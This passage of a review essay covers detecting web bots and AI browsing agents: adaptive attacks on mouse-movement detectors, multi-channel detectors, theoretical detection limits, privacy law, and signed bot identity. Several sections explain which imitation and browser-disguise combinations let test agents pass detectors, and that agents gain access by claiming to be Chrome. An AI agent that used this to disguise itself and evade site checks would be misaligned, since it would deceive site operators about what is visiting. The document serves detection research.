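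The detector's main opponent was SigmaDrift, which the study's own researchers built from theories of how people control their movements. They meant it to be the strongest possible parametric generator, meaning one that computes paths from fixed equations with adjustable settings. The detector caught more than 99.5% of artificial movements and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human ones.

Then the attacker and the detector adapted to each other for five rounds. The attacker knew the 17 features and used Bayesian optimization, a search that learns from earlier attempts which settings to try next. The detector retrained in response. The attacker couldn't keep up its evasion, and after retraining its average evasion score settled at 0.010. (An average score isn't necessarily the share of movements that pass, so this may not mean that 1% got through.)

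Two parts of the design make these results more convincing than most. The researchers always tested the detector on people who weren't in the training data. They also removed 15 features that depended on how often the mouse reported its position, which a classifier could have used to tell apart two recording methods instead of people and bots.

The low false-positive rate is still based on only 29 people. If 10% of the population moved in a distinctive way, perhaps because of a tremor or an unusual device, a random group of 29 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The rate is also per movement, so someone who makes 50 movements during a visit, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one. A site would have to combine the evidence from many movements before acting.

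### Why learned generators are a separate question

An optimizer adjusting a parametric generator can produce only the movements that the generator's equations allow. Suppose people make more corrections when the target is small, but the equations use the same number for every target. The optimizer can match the human average, but no setting will make the number vary with target size. A detector that learns this difference can keep using it in every remaining round of the test.

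The SigmaDrift study makes a stronger version of this argument. When its researchers removed one of the four families of features at a time, the results suggested that parametric generators can't satisfy all four at once, because each family reflects a different mechanism in the human body. That may be true of such generators, but it can't be true of all artificial movement, because a replayed recording of a person satisfies all four.

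A neural network trained on whole recordings can learn the connections between features without anyone writing equations for the mechanisms behind them, but it may also leave flaws of its own. Learned generators did worse than simple curves in one experiment and evaded a detector more than half the time in another, so the results from SigmaDrift don't settle how well learned generators evade detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* examines whether detectors trained only on simpler imitations recognize movements from a learned generator.

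### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Defenses for neural networks have a poor record against new attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recount that two early ones, feature squeezing and defensive distillation, failed against stronger attacks. Many later defenses hid the gradient that attacks follow, and researchers then designed an attack that worked without it. Those defenses had blocked the existing attacks without making the models any harder to fool.

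Testing with only one attack can also make a tree-based model look more robust than it is. One of the attacks that Silva and colleagues ran on the CatBoost model changed no predictions, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the model was perfectly robust. The four attacks that followed the data's rules passed malicious records off as harmless in 0%, 12%, 48% and 85% of attempts. The average is 36%, but an attacker can use the one that works 85% of the time.

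Silva and colleagues combine several such measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scored 65 ("robust") when they averaged over the attacks and 13 ("not robust") in the worst case. When they used the original versions of the general-purpose attacks, which mostly produced impossible records, even the worst-case score was 73. Zeng and colleagues also found that how they handled impossible records could change which type of model seemed most robust.

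Tests on mouse movement can also limit the attacker too much. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) compares four defenses for systems that recognize a user by mouse movement, with data from 21 people. The attackers replaced only one of every ten movements with an artificial one, although a bot can generate all ten.

A convincing test of a bot detector would let the attacker know how the defense works, require it to move and finish its task in a real browser, and let it try again each time the detector retrains. The timing of the measurement also matters. The SigmaDrift study's 0.010 was measured after the detector had retrained. The reinforcement-learning bots from Iliou's group, which changed their browsing rather than their mouse paths, evaded the detector even after it was retrained.

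On a live site, bots keep arriving between retrainings. Suppose a detector retrains weekly and at first catches 99% of bots, but after two days the bots' operator finds a disguise that reduces this to 20%. Over the week, the detector catches (2 × 99% + 5 × 20%) / 7, or about 43% of bots, although it would catch 99% in a test right after each retraining.

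## Combined detectors against bots that imitate every channel at once

Between retrainings, a site can make evasion harder by checking several signal channels in the same visit. A bot then has to pass every check, and a change that helps it in one channel may contradict its signals in another.

### What combining channels gains and costs

Suppose a site runs several checks and flags a visit if any one of them does. Check $i$ catches a share $d_i$ of bots and wrongly flags a share $q_i$ of people. If the checks make their errors independently, the combined rates are

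$$d = 1-\prod_i (1-d_i), \qquad q = 1-\prod_i (1-q_i)$$

If three checks each catch 60% of bots, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if each wrongly flags 1% of people, together they flag 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. To bring the total down to 1%, the site has to hold each check to about 0.33%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each check then catches only about 45% of bots, and the three together catch 83%, still well above the 60% that one check catches at the same false-positive rate.

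In practice, the checks' errors overlap. Someone with a privacy browser may fail several checks, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate below 2.97% but concentrates the false alarms on the same people. Overlap also reduces how many more bots the combined checks catch, because a bot that passes one check will probably pass the others. Suppose half of all bots are careless and every check catches them, while the other half are careful and each check catches 20% of them. Each check catches 60% of all bots, but the three together catch 74%, rather than the 94% they would catch if their errors were independent.

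A site can also combine weak evidence from several checks. Suppose a visitor's mouse movement, browser properties and network traits are each three times as common among bots as among people. None of them justifies a flag alone, but if they are independent, the combination is 27 times as common among bots. On a site where 1% of visitors are bots, the probability that this visitor is a bot is 27/(27 + 99), or about 21%, which may justify a challenge but not a block.

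When Kang and colleagues combined all their features, the other channels did not improve detection on complete sessions, because behavior alone had already identified every agent and person. The agents also weren't trying to pass as people. Kang and colleagues expect that a bot imitating only some channels would still be detectable through contradictions between channels, but they left testing this to future work.

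### An agent built to imitate every channel

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues at Simon Fraser University tested bot detectors against an agent that hides signs of automation, reports consistent browser and network properties, and imitates human mouse movement and typing, all in the same visit.

They first sent it to 80 protected pages from a public benchmark, and it reached 71 (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 94%). The best earlier result on the same pages was 77%, but it came from older runs over other network connections, so the imitation may not explain the whole gap.

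This figure measures the share of pages that let the agent in, not how human it looked. The benchmark doesn't show which channel determined access or whether the agent could then finish a task. An ordinary automated browser with a visible window reached 50% of the pages, compared with 2% for one without a window. Many of these sites evidently admit bots that do little to look human.

The researchers built a benchmark, MimicTrace, to examine the channels separately. It has a page to browse, a simple form, and a form that reveals more questions as the visitor fills it in. It records all four channels in each session, and its server checks whether the submitted answers are correct. It also imports sessions that other research groups have released.

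### Detectors tested as released

The researchers ran two published detectors without retraining them. One was the behavioral classifier from *FP-Agent*, which Wang and colleagues had trained on seven agents and a group of students. It labeled every browser tested as automated when the software clicked and typed in its usual way. When the software used the full imitation of human behavior, the classifier labeled all 30 sessions human, whether or not the browser was disguised.

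Imitating mouse movement alone had nearly the same effect, while imitating typing alone didn't change the verdict. Even paths from a simple public generator evaded detection, although a classifier trained on them could distinguish them from human paths almost perfectly. *FP-Agent* counts pointer events but doesn't measure the pointer's speed or acceleration. The agents it trained on barely moved the pointer, so it probably learned to treat plenty of movement as a sign of a person.

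The other frozen detector was AgentShield, which Ali, Karim and colleagues presented in October 2026. As Nilforushan and colleagues describe it, AgentShield uses forms that change while the visitor fills them in. It measures how much the pointer moves, how long the visitor holds each key and how quickly they respond to a new field. Ali and colleagues had tested it on agents instructed to behave like people, and left custom-built agents for later work.

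| Visitor | Form sessions | Flagged by AgentShield |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with their usual behavior | 139 | 139 |
| People | 11 | 0 |
| Simple public imitator | 10 | 0 |
| Test agent | 10 | 0 |

The test agent also filled in all ten forms correctly. The simple imitator passed AgentShield even though it held keys down for only about a quarter as long as people did, apparently because it moved the pointer a lot. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a bot behaves like a person.

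AgentShield flagged none of the 11 human sessions, but these are too few to show how often it flags people. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to about 28%, and six of its authors produced all the sessions.

### Retraining on better imitations

Nilforushan and colleagues also compared single pieces of generated behavior with human recordings. They trained detectors on simple public imitators and tested those detectors on the team's own learned generators. They then trained new detectors on the learned generators' output.

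| Detector trained on | Tested on | AUC, typing | AUC, mouse movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitators and people | Learned generators | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Learned generators and people | Learned generators | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| People only | Learned generators | 0.61–0.64 | 0.51–0.52 |

Detectors trained on the simple imitators scored at least 0.97 against them but did no better than guessing against the learned generators. Retraining helped, though the detectors were still far weaker than they had been against the simple imitators.

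An AUC of 0.72 is also less useful than it may sound. If scores follow bell curves of equal width whose centers lie $s$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to $s \approx 0.82$. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human movements, the detector would catch $\Phi(0.82 - 2.33)$, or about 7% of generated ones. For typing, with an AUC of 0.68, it would catch about 5%.

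A visit contains many movements, though, and averaging the scores of $n$ independent movements multiplies $s$ by $\sqrt{n}$. With 25 movements, the same detector would catch about 96% of bots at a 1% false-positive rate. The real gain would be smaller because one person's movements resemble each other, so someone with an unusual style would look unusual all 25 times. Still, a small flaw that recurs in every movement could help detect a bot over a long visit.

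The mouse result also depends on test data from only three users, one of whom supplied less than 1% of it. The AUC for individual users ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. When the researchers compared the generator's paths with recordings from *FP-Agent* instead, the AUC was 0.99. But both the task and the recording method differed, so it isn't clear which of them made the paths easier to recognize.

Retraining worked much better for the classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues used to tell language models apart. They changed the agents' instructions so that all the models followed the same browsing procedure. On one shopping task, macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining on the changed behavior raised it to 0.955. Random delays between actions also weakened the classifier without retraining. Retraining restored most of its performance by making it rely less on timing and more on what the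 agents did.

These changes hid some of each model's typical behavior but didn't give the models a common behavior to copy, which may be why so much evidence remained. A generator trained on human recordings is meant to remove the differences that a retrained detector needs.

In both studies, the researchers could retrain their detectors because they knew who or what had produced each session. A live site may have labeled undetected bots as people, and retraining on those visits would make the detector accept more bots.

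### Three components and 172 sessions

For the combined test, Nilforushan and colleagues flagged a session if any of three components flagged it. The first was a random forest that evaluated behavior. The second was a set of consistency checks for contradictions between browser and network properties and for signs that the browser or its input didn't work as it should. The third checked for graphics and audio output that didn't occur in the human reference data.

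The combined rule flagged 150 of 172 sessions.

| Type of session | Sessions | Flagged by consistency checks | Flagged by behavior | Flagged by any component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser, usual automated behavior | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Ordinary browser, behavior imitated in full | 24 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
| Disguised browser, usual automated behavior | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Disguised browser, only mouse or only typing imitated | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
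| Partly disguised browser, behavior imitated in full | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Disguised browser, behavior imitated in full | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other tools | 64 | 24 | 51 | 63 |

The second and third rows show why combining channels helps. The behavior model missed 20 of the 24 sessions with imitated behavior in an ordinary browser, but the consistency checks caught all of them. The disguised browser passed every consistency check, but its automated behavior was easy to recognize. This supports what Kang and colleagues expected of bots that imitate only some channels.

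However, bots that fully imitated human behavior got past the detector in nine of 12 sessions even when the browser hid only some of its automation traces. The researchers write that only bots that hid all the traces and fully imitated behavior evaded all the checks. That is true in that no other type of session went entirely unflagged, but getting in three times out of four is enough for most operators.

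The detector caught none of the 12 sessions that used the full combination, but this sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 26%, so the true detection rate could be as high as about one in four.

The overall rate of 87% (150 out of 172) is a poor estimate of the rate on a live site because the researchers chose how many sessions of each type to run.

The combined rule wrongly flagged four of 155 human records (2.58%) from the *FP-Agent* study. All four false alarms came from the behavior model, so the extra components added none in this sample. The consistency checks between properties flagged none of the study's 546 human records.

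The sample is narrow, though. The researchers used the same 155 records to choose the thresholds, and they collected no visits of their own from people using phones, privacy extensions or assistive tools. Earlier consistency rules had flagged every visit from the privacy-focused Tor Browser. The test agent ran only on Windows in a Chromium-based browser.

Even a false positive rate of 2.58% would be too high for many sites. If 1% of visitors are bots and the detector catches them all, only 28% of the visitors it flags will be bots.

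Another weakness of the search for unfamiliar graphics and audio output is that its human reference came from a few dozen students. The search flagged 12 sessions that neither of the other components caught, all from one tool, but a device that none of the students owned could produce the same output. Without this component, the combined rule flagged 138 sessions.

### When the device is new

The seven agents in the *FP-Agent* records used only seven devices. Nilforushan and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on these records identified the agents or just their devices. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a weighted sum of the features, and varied which records they left out of training.

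| What the test data had in common with the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices, but not the same browsers | 0.980 |
| Devices, but not the same agents | 0.977 |
| No devices | 0.618 |
| No devices, browser properties only | 0.540 |
| No devices, consistency features only | 0.774 |

Leaving an agent out of the training data hardly affected the classifier, because another agent had usually run on the same computer. But the classifier lost most of its ability when all data from that computer was left out. It had learned to recognize the researchers' computers, and a site can't expect its bots to run on those.

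Consistency features did best on new devices because a contradiction doesn't depend on the device. But most of their 0.774 score came from a few agents with obvious contradictions. The rules flagged 1,954 of 1,983 records from ChatGPT Agent and Manus, but only one of 5,190 records from the other five agents.

When the researchers tested a model trained on *FP-Agent*'s browser properties on their own honey site, its AUC was between 0.25 and 0.41, depending on the type of bot. An AUC below 0.5 means the model usually rated the bots as more human than the people.

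In the same records, the honey site's server had added extra location headers to the agents' requests but not to the students'. A classifier given only the names of these headers reached a perfect AUC of 1.000 without learning anything about agents. The researchers removed the headers before running their tests.

### When the family of bots is new

A detector can also fail because its training data didn't include the type of bot, even if it did include the device. *LOBO* (2018), a study of classifiers for Twitter bots, proposed a test for this called "leave one botnet out". The researcher trains the detector on every family of bots except one, tests it on the missing family, and repeats this for each family.

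Nilforushan and colleagues ran a similar test on four families of disguised browsers, and used people whose devices were also new to the detector.

| Family left out of training | AUC | Bots detected |
|---|---|---|
| Test agent's browser | 0.53 | 0% |
| Public tool A | 0.91 | 33% |
| Public tool B | 0.95 | 73% |
| Public tool C | 0.96 | 67% |

Training on three families of disguised browsers helped against a fourth if it was a public tool, but not against the test agent. The threshold also matters a lot, since the detector ranked Tool A's sessions well but flagged only a third of them. The false-positive rate varied from 3.2% to 7.9% between the tests, so it is fairer to compare AUCs than detection rates.

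A site doesn't have to identify a new bot if it can tell that the bot is unlike any it knows. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with language models by leaving one model out of training and checking whether the classifier recognized its sessions as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 for one. But the model that was easiest to identify when it was included in training was among the hardest to recognize as new, with an AUC below 0.5 on three of four tasks. So a bot can have a distinctive pattern that a classifier would easily learn from examples, but still resemble known visitors to a classifier that hasn't seen any.

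### The time between actions

Nilforushan and colleagues conclude that timing between actions remains a useful signal. Their generators imitate how people move or type within a single action, but between actions the language model still has to examine the page and decide what to do next.

When a new field appeared in the changing form, the test agent took 3.7 seconds on average to respond, and people took 4.7. The agent's times also varied much less, from 3.3 to 4.2 seconds across its five sessions, while people's ranged from 2.2 to 9.0. But all of the agent's times fell within the human range, so a site couldn't flag a single visit by its response time. It would have to link several visits by the same bot to notice how little its times varied.

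The researchers looked for further differences by training classifiers to separate ten form sessions by the test agent from the 11 human ones. The classifier that used mouse features had an AUC of 0.986, even though the agent's movements matched people's in speed and straightness. The agent still differed in its timing at the transitions between parts of an action. After the researchers made this timing more human, the AUC fell to 0.782. Defenders can use a difference like this to detect bots, but an attacker who learns about it can reduce it.

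A classifier that used only the session's general pace reached an AUC of 0.594, which wasn't significantly different from guessing. With so few sessions, this result doesn't show that the agent's pace was human, but it doesn't strongly support the researchers' conclusion either.

Nilforushan and colleagues suggest making the delay easier to measure by changing the page slightly during an action. Current agents look at the page, make a plan and then act on a fixed target, so a person may adjust to the change at once while the agent continues with its old plan. Nobody has yet measured how well this works, and a site would have to avoid flagging people with slow connections or assistive tools, who may also react late.

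## Limits of telling people from bots, and defenses that do not depend on it

A detector can only use differences between bots and people that show up in the signals it records. If those differences are small, even the best possible classifier will do badly, however much data it trains on. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on how well any detector can do, given the size of the differences. Their paper is about text, but the proof holds for any two groups, including bot visits and human visits.

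### The best that any detector can do

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV. Take any collection of possible visits, such as all visits with fewer than 20 mouse events, and compare the share of bot visits in it with the share of human visits in it. TV is the largest gap that any collection gives:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A \,\bigl|P_{\text{bot}}(A) - P_{\text{human}}(A)\bigr|$$

It is 0 if bots and people look identical, and 1 if no visit could have come from either group.

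The visits that a detector flags are also a collection, so the gap between its detection rate $d$ and its false-positive rate $q$ can't be larger than TV:

$$d \le q + \mathrm{TV}$$

If TV is 0.3 and the site accepts 1% false positives, it can catch at most 31% of bots. The same inequality, applied at every threshold, limits the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

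For a TV of 0.3, this gives 0.755.

The real ceiling can be much lower than 31%. Suppose there are only three types of visit:

| Type of visit | Share of human visits | Share of bot visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

Flagging every type C visit catches 50% of bot visits and wrongly flags 20% of human visits, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is 0.3. A site that accepts only 1% false positives can flag one in 20 type C visits at random, which catches 2.5% of bot visits. With the same TV and false positive limit, the site could catch 31% only if 31% of bot visits were of a type that made up 1% of human visits.

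The total variation distance (TV) between human and bot behavior is hard to measure directly, but a detector's results give a lower bound on it. When Nilforushan and colleagues retrained a detector on paths from their learned generator, it reached an AUC of 0.72, which implies a TV of at least 0.25 for single mouse movements in their test data. A detector's failure doesn't give an upper bound, because a better detector might find a difference that it missed.

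### New signals and repeated visits

The total variation distance (TV) between people's behavior and bots' behavior depends on which signals the site records. Recording another signal can't reduce TV and may increase it. For example, a bot whose mouse movements are indistinguishable from a person's may still react too slowly when the page changes.

A site can also collect more evidence about the same visitor. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the TV between two sets of $n$ independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as $n$ grows, unless the two groups are identical. In the example above, 50 independent visits raise TV from 0.3 to at least 0.97. Halving the TV for a single visit can quadruple the number of visits needed to reach the same level.

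Sadasivan and colleagues object that samples from one source are often correlated and that a detector may get few of them. Both objections apply to websites, because one person's movements resemble each other and bots can make their visits hard to link.

The bound also holds when a bot imitates one particular group of people rather than the average person. If a bot closely imitates people who navigate with a keyboard, for example, no detector can catch it much more often than it flags those people.

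### When the right label doesn't help

A site can label a visitor correctly and still make the wrong decision. If a bot operator hires someone to solve a challenge, there is no bot for the detector to find, but a bot may take over the session a second later. An operator can also automate a rack of real phones, whose screens, fonts and encrypted connections are all genuine.

Even if a site recognizes an agent working for a customer, blocking it may lose a sale or turn away someone who needs help with a form.

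Whether a visitor is a human or a bot is therefore an imperfect proxy for what the site's operator wants to know, such as whether the visitor will pay for the goods, is allowed to use the account or is copying the whole catalog.

### People who are wrongly flagged

Most published false-positive rates come from students or small groups of volunteers, and researchers seldom report separate rates for people with disabilities. Their rates are probably higher, because detectors recognize web agents by signs such as clicks without pointer movement and text without typing. Someone who navigates by keyboard can also activate a button without moving a pointer, and dictation software can insert a whole phrase without any keystrokes. A tremor, or a device that follows head movements, can produce pointer paths unlike any in the training data.

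An acceptable overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate among people who use assistive tools. Suppose 1% of a site's human visitors use such tools, and the detector flags half of them but only 0.5% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. A small test may also miss the problem because it includes nobody who uses these tools.

The same people are also likely to be flagged on every visit and on other sites that use the same provider. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, though not all of those sites use it to block bots.

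A person mistaken for a bot may face anything from an extra puzzle to a lost account. *Balancing Security and Privacy* (Martínez Llamas, Vranckaert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of travelers who can't reach their bank accounts because their location or the frequency of their requests looks suspicious. A CAPTCHA is a poor way to correct the mistake for someone whose disability makes it hard to solve.

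### What European privacy law allows

Collecting more signals or linking more visits may improve detection, but it also means monitoring people more closely. Martínez Llamas and colleagues examined what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows and concluded that nearly everything a bot detector collects can be personal data, including IP addresses and anything a site infers from other data.

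A site needs a legal basis to use such data. Consent works poorly because the check has to run whether or not the visitor agrees. The researchers consider "legitimate interest" the usual basis, because the GDPR recognizes network security as such an interest. The site must show that the processing is necessary and that the visitor's rights don't outweigh its interest. Using the same data to profile people for an unrelated purpose would fail this test. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent to store information such as cookies on a visitor's device. It makes an exception for storage that is strictly necessary for a service the visitor requested.

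Mouse and typing patterns can also count as biometric data. The GDPR's strict rules on such data apply when a site uses it to identify a particular person. According to Martínez Llamas and colleagues, sorting people from bots doesn't trigger those rules. Recognizing individual visitors by their movements would, and so would inferring sensitive facts about them. A detector that learned to recognize tremors might therefore be processing health data. The more a site links behavior across visits to gather evidence, the closer it comes to identifying people.

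The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing to show someone a news article probably doesn't qualify, but locking someone out of a bank account might. The researchers believe the law permits automated blocking for security, as long as a person can correct mistakes, even if only afterwards. They also cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a bot score that one company calculates and another uses to refuse service.

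Where these rules apply, the site also has to explain the logic of its decisions in terms an average user can understand. But detection companies keep their features secret so that bots can't match them. Prosopo's *Bot detection and compliance* (2026) advertises that the company gives a readable reason for every block. Such reasons would help people who are wrongly flagged, but detailed ones could also help bot operators.

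Martínez Llamas and colleagues found that most bot detectors would not be subject to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as the law stood in March 2025. The exceptions were detectors that identify individuals by biometrics and those that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, which can include cloud services and content delivery networks.

Technical measures can reduce the loss of privacy, but they have drawbacks. A site can store a hash of each IP address instead of the address itself. But the older IPv4 format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so an attacker can hash them all and look up the original. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, but makes it harder to compare the addresses with public lists of known attackers. Adding random noise to browser properties protects people's identities, but can also hide the contradictions that expose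 a bot.

### Limits on what a visitor can do

A site can avoid some of these problems by limiting what any visitor does. Rate limits, which are among the oldest defenses and still common, cap how many requests an address or account can make in a given time. A request count measures how much the site is being used but doesn't identify who or what is making the requests.

Operators get around these limits by spreading the work across many accounts. If a shop allows four tickets per account, someone who wants 2,000 tickets needs 500 accounts. At $2 per account, this adds 50 cents to the cost of each ticket, which won't deter anyone who expects to resell it for a $50 profit. The limit works better if accounts are expensive to create, but that also makes them harder for ordinary customers to get.

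Limits on IP addresses can hurt people who share one, for instance in an office. Web agents make this worse because, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out, they act for millions of people while the server sees only the intermediary. If one customer of an agent service misbehaves, blocking the service's address blocks the others too. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act against a single account behind a shared agent. If every site received the same identifier for a person, sites could combine their records of that person's visits, so a different identifier for each site would protect privacy better.

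*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the heads of public services and businesses, also recommends safeguards on important actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These protect the customer even when the site can't tell who is clicking. But the confirmation has to reach the person by a separate route, because an agent in the browser could otherwise confirm its own purchase. None of these safeguards helps against scraping, because a scraper only needs to read the site.

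### Proof of work and device attestation

Proof of work makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle before the page loads. Typically, the server sends a random string, and the browser searches for a number that, when hashed with the string, produces a hash starting with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, but the server can check the answer with a single hash. A correct answer shows that a computer did the work, but not whether a person or a bot was using it.

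Anubis, a free tool, works this way, and Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode also sends computational challenges to suspicious visitors. These challenges stop simple programs that can't run the page's script, but any bot in a real browser can solve them. Every agent that Fayolle and colleagues tested against Anubis did so. Solving them also costs a bot's operator little. If each page takes one second of computing, a million pages take 278 hours, which costs about $14 at five cents an hour. Making the challenge ten times harder raises this to about $140, but people then have to wait ten seconds, and longer on a slow phone. Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

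In device attestation, a phone or computer uses a built-in secret key, certified by its manufacturer, to prove that it is a genuine model running approved software. This prevents a bot on a rented server from passing as a phone by reporting false properties. But a rack of real phones still passes, and so does an agent on its user's own phone.

Apple's devices have supported a form of this for websites since 2022, designed so that the site doesn't learn which device is visiting. Google proposed a system for Chrome in 2023 but dropped it after critics objected that it could let a few companies decide which devices and browsers may use the web. Such a system could also shut out people with old devices or unusual operating systems.

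Anonymous credentials are a more general version of the same idea, in which a trusted issuer vouches for a visitor without telling the site who the visitor is. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* links to a company post that argues for an open system of such credentials in which the client keeps control. But if a site can't tell which credentials belong to the same visitor, it can't count how many each visitor uses, so the issuer has to limit how many each visitor gets. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Cloudflare and browser makers were developing a protocol to verify legitimate access by both people and agents.

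### Signed bot identity

Honest bots can help by identifying themselves. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) describes how sites already verify some of them using domain-name records or published IP addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The bot's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The bot signs part of each request with the private key and includes the web address, so the site can fetch the public key and check the signature.

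According to the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a given web address signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a script can also use an agent's authenticated identity. A bot with a bad reputation can move to a new web address and start again.

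The signatures also have technical weaknesses. In the simplest permitted form, a signature covers the name of the site but not the page requested. Anyone who observes it can reuse it anywhere on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An operator can withdraw a stolen key, but sites that have stored a copy may accept it until the copy expires. Patton, an engineer at Cloudflare, has questioned whether the method is secure enough and has proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection.

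The most basic limit is that bots don't have to sign their requests. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request is no evidence that its sender is human, automated or trying to hide. Adoption is also still early. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around October 12, 2026, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

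### What honesty costs a bot

Bots have little reason to identify themselves if sites respond by blocking them. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested 4,705 of the most popular sites for such blocking in October 2026. They requested the same pages repeatedly with the same software from the same network, changing only the name in the user-agent string, and counted how often a site refused a request that it accepted under Chrome's name.

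| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for users | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which does the same | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

In a related comparison, 61% of the refusals that software received under AI names disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. An operator who can't prove a bot's identity can therefore often gain access by lying about it, so detectors have more disguised traffic to find.

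Proof of identity seems to help a lot. The researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses the company's published addresses, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their own software when it called itself "Claude-User". The fetcher received 77% of the pages, and the sites blocked only 2%. For most of the rest, the fetcher itself declined to open the page. The sites apparently objected more to the unproven claim of identity than to the agent. But the test covered only one company's fetcher, which differed from the researchers' software in more than its address. It also didn't involve signatures, so it is only indirect evidence for them.

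Chen and colleagues favor signed requests because a small operator could then prove its identity without owning a block of addresses. However, being recognized doesn't guarantee access. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a site with an identity layer must still decide whether to let the identified requester in.

A few companies strongly influence that decision. Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for websites, served 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare approves the bots on its "verified" list by hand. The rules are also hard to see from outside, since 88% of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose robots.txt files didn't ask those agents to stay away.

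Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown research bot 0.9% of the time, compared with 32% for sites behind Akamai, so a bot's access can depend on which company a site uses.
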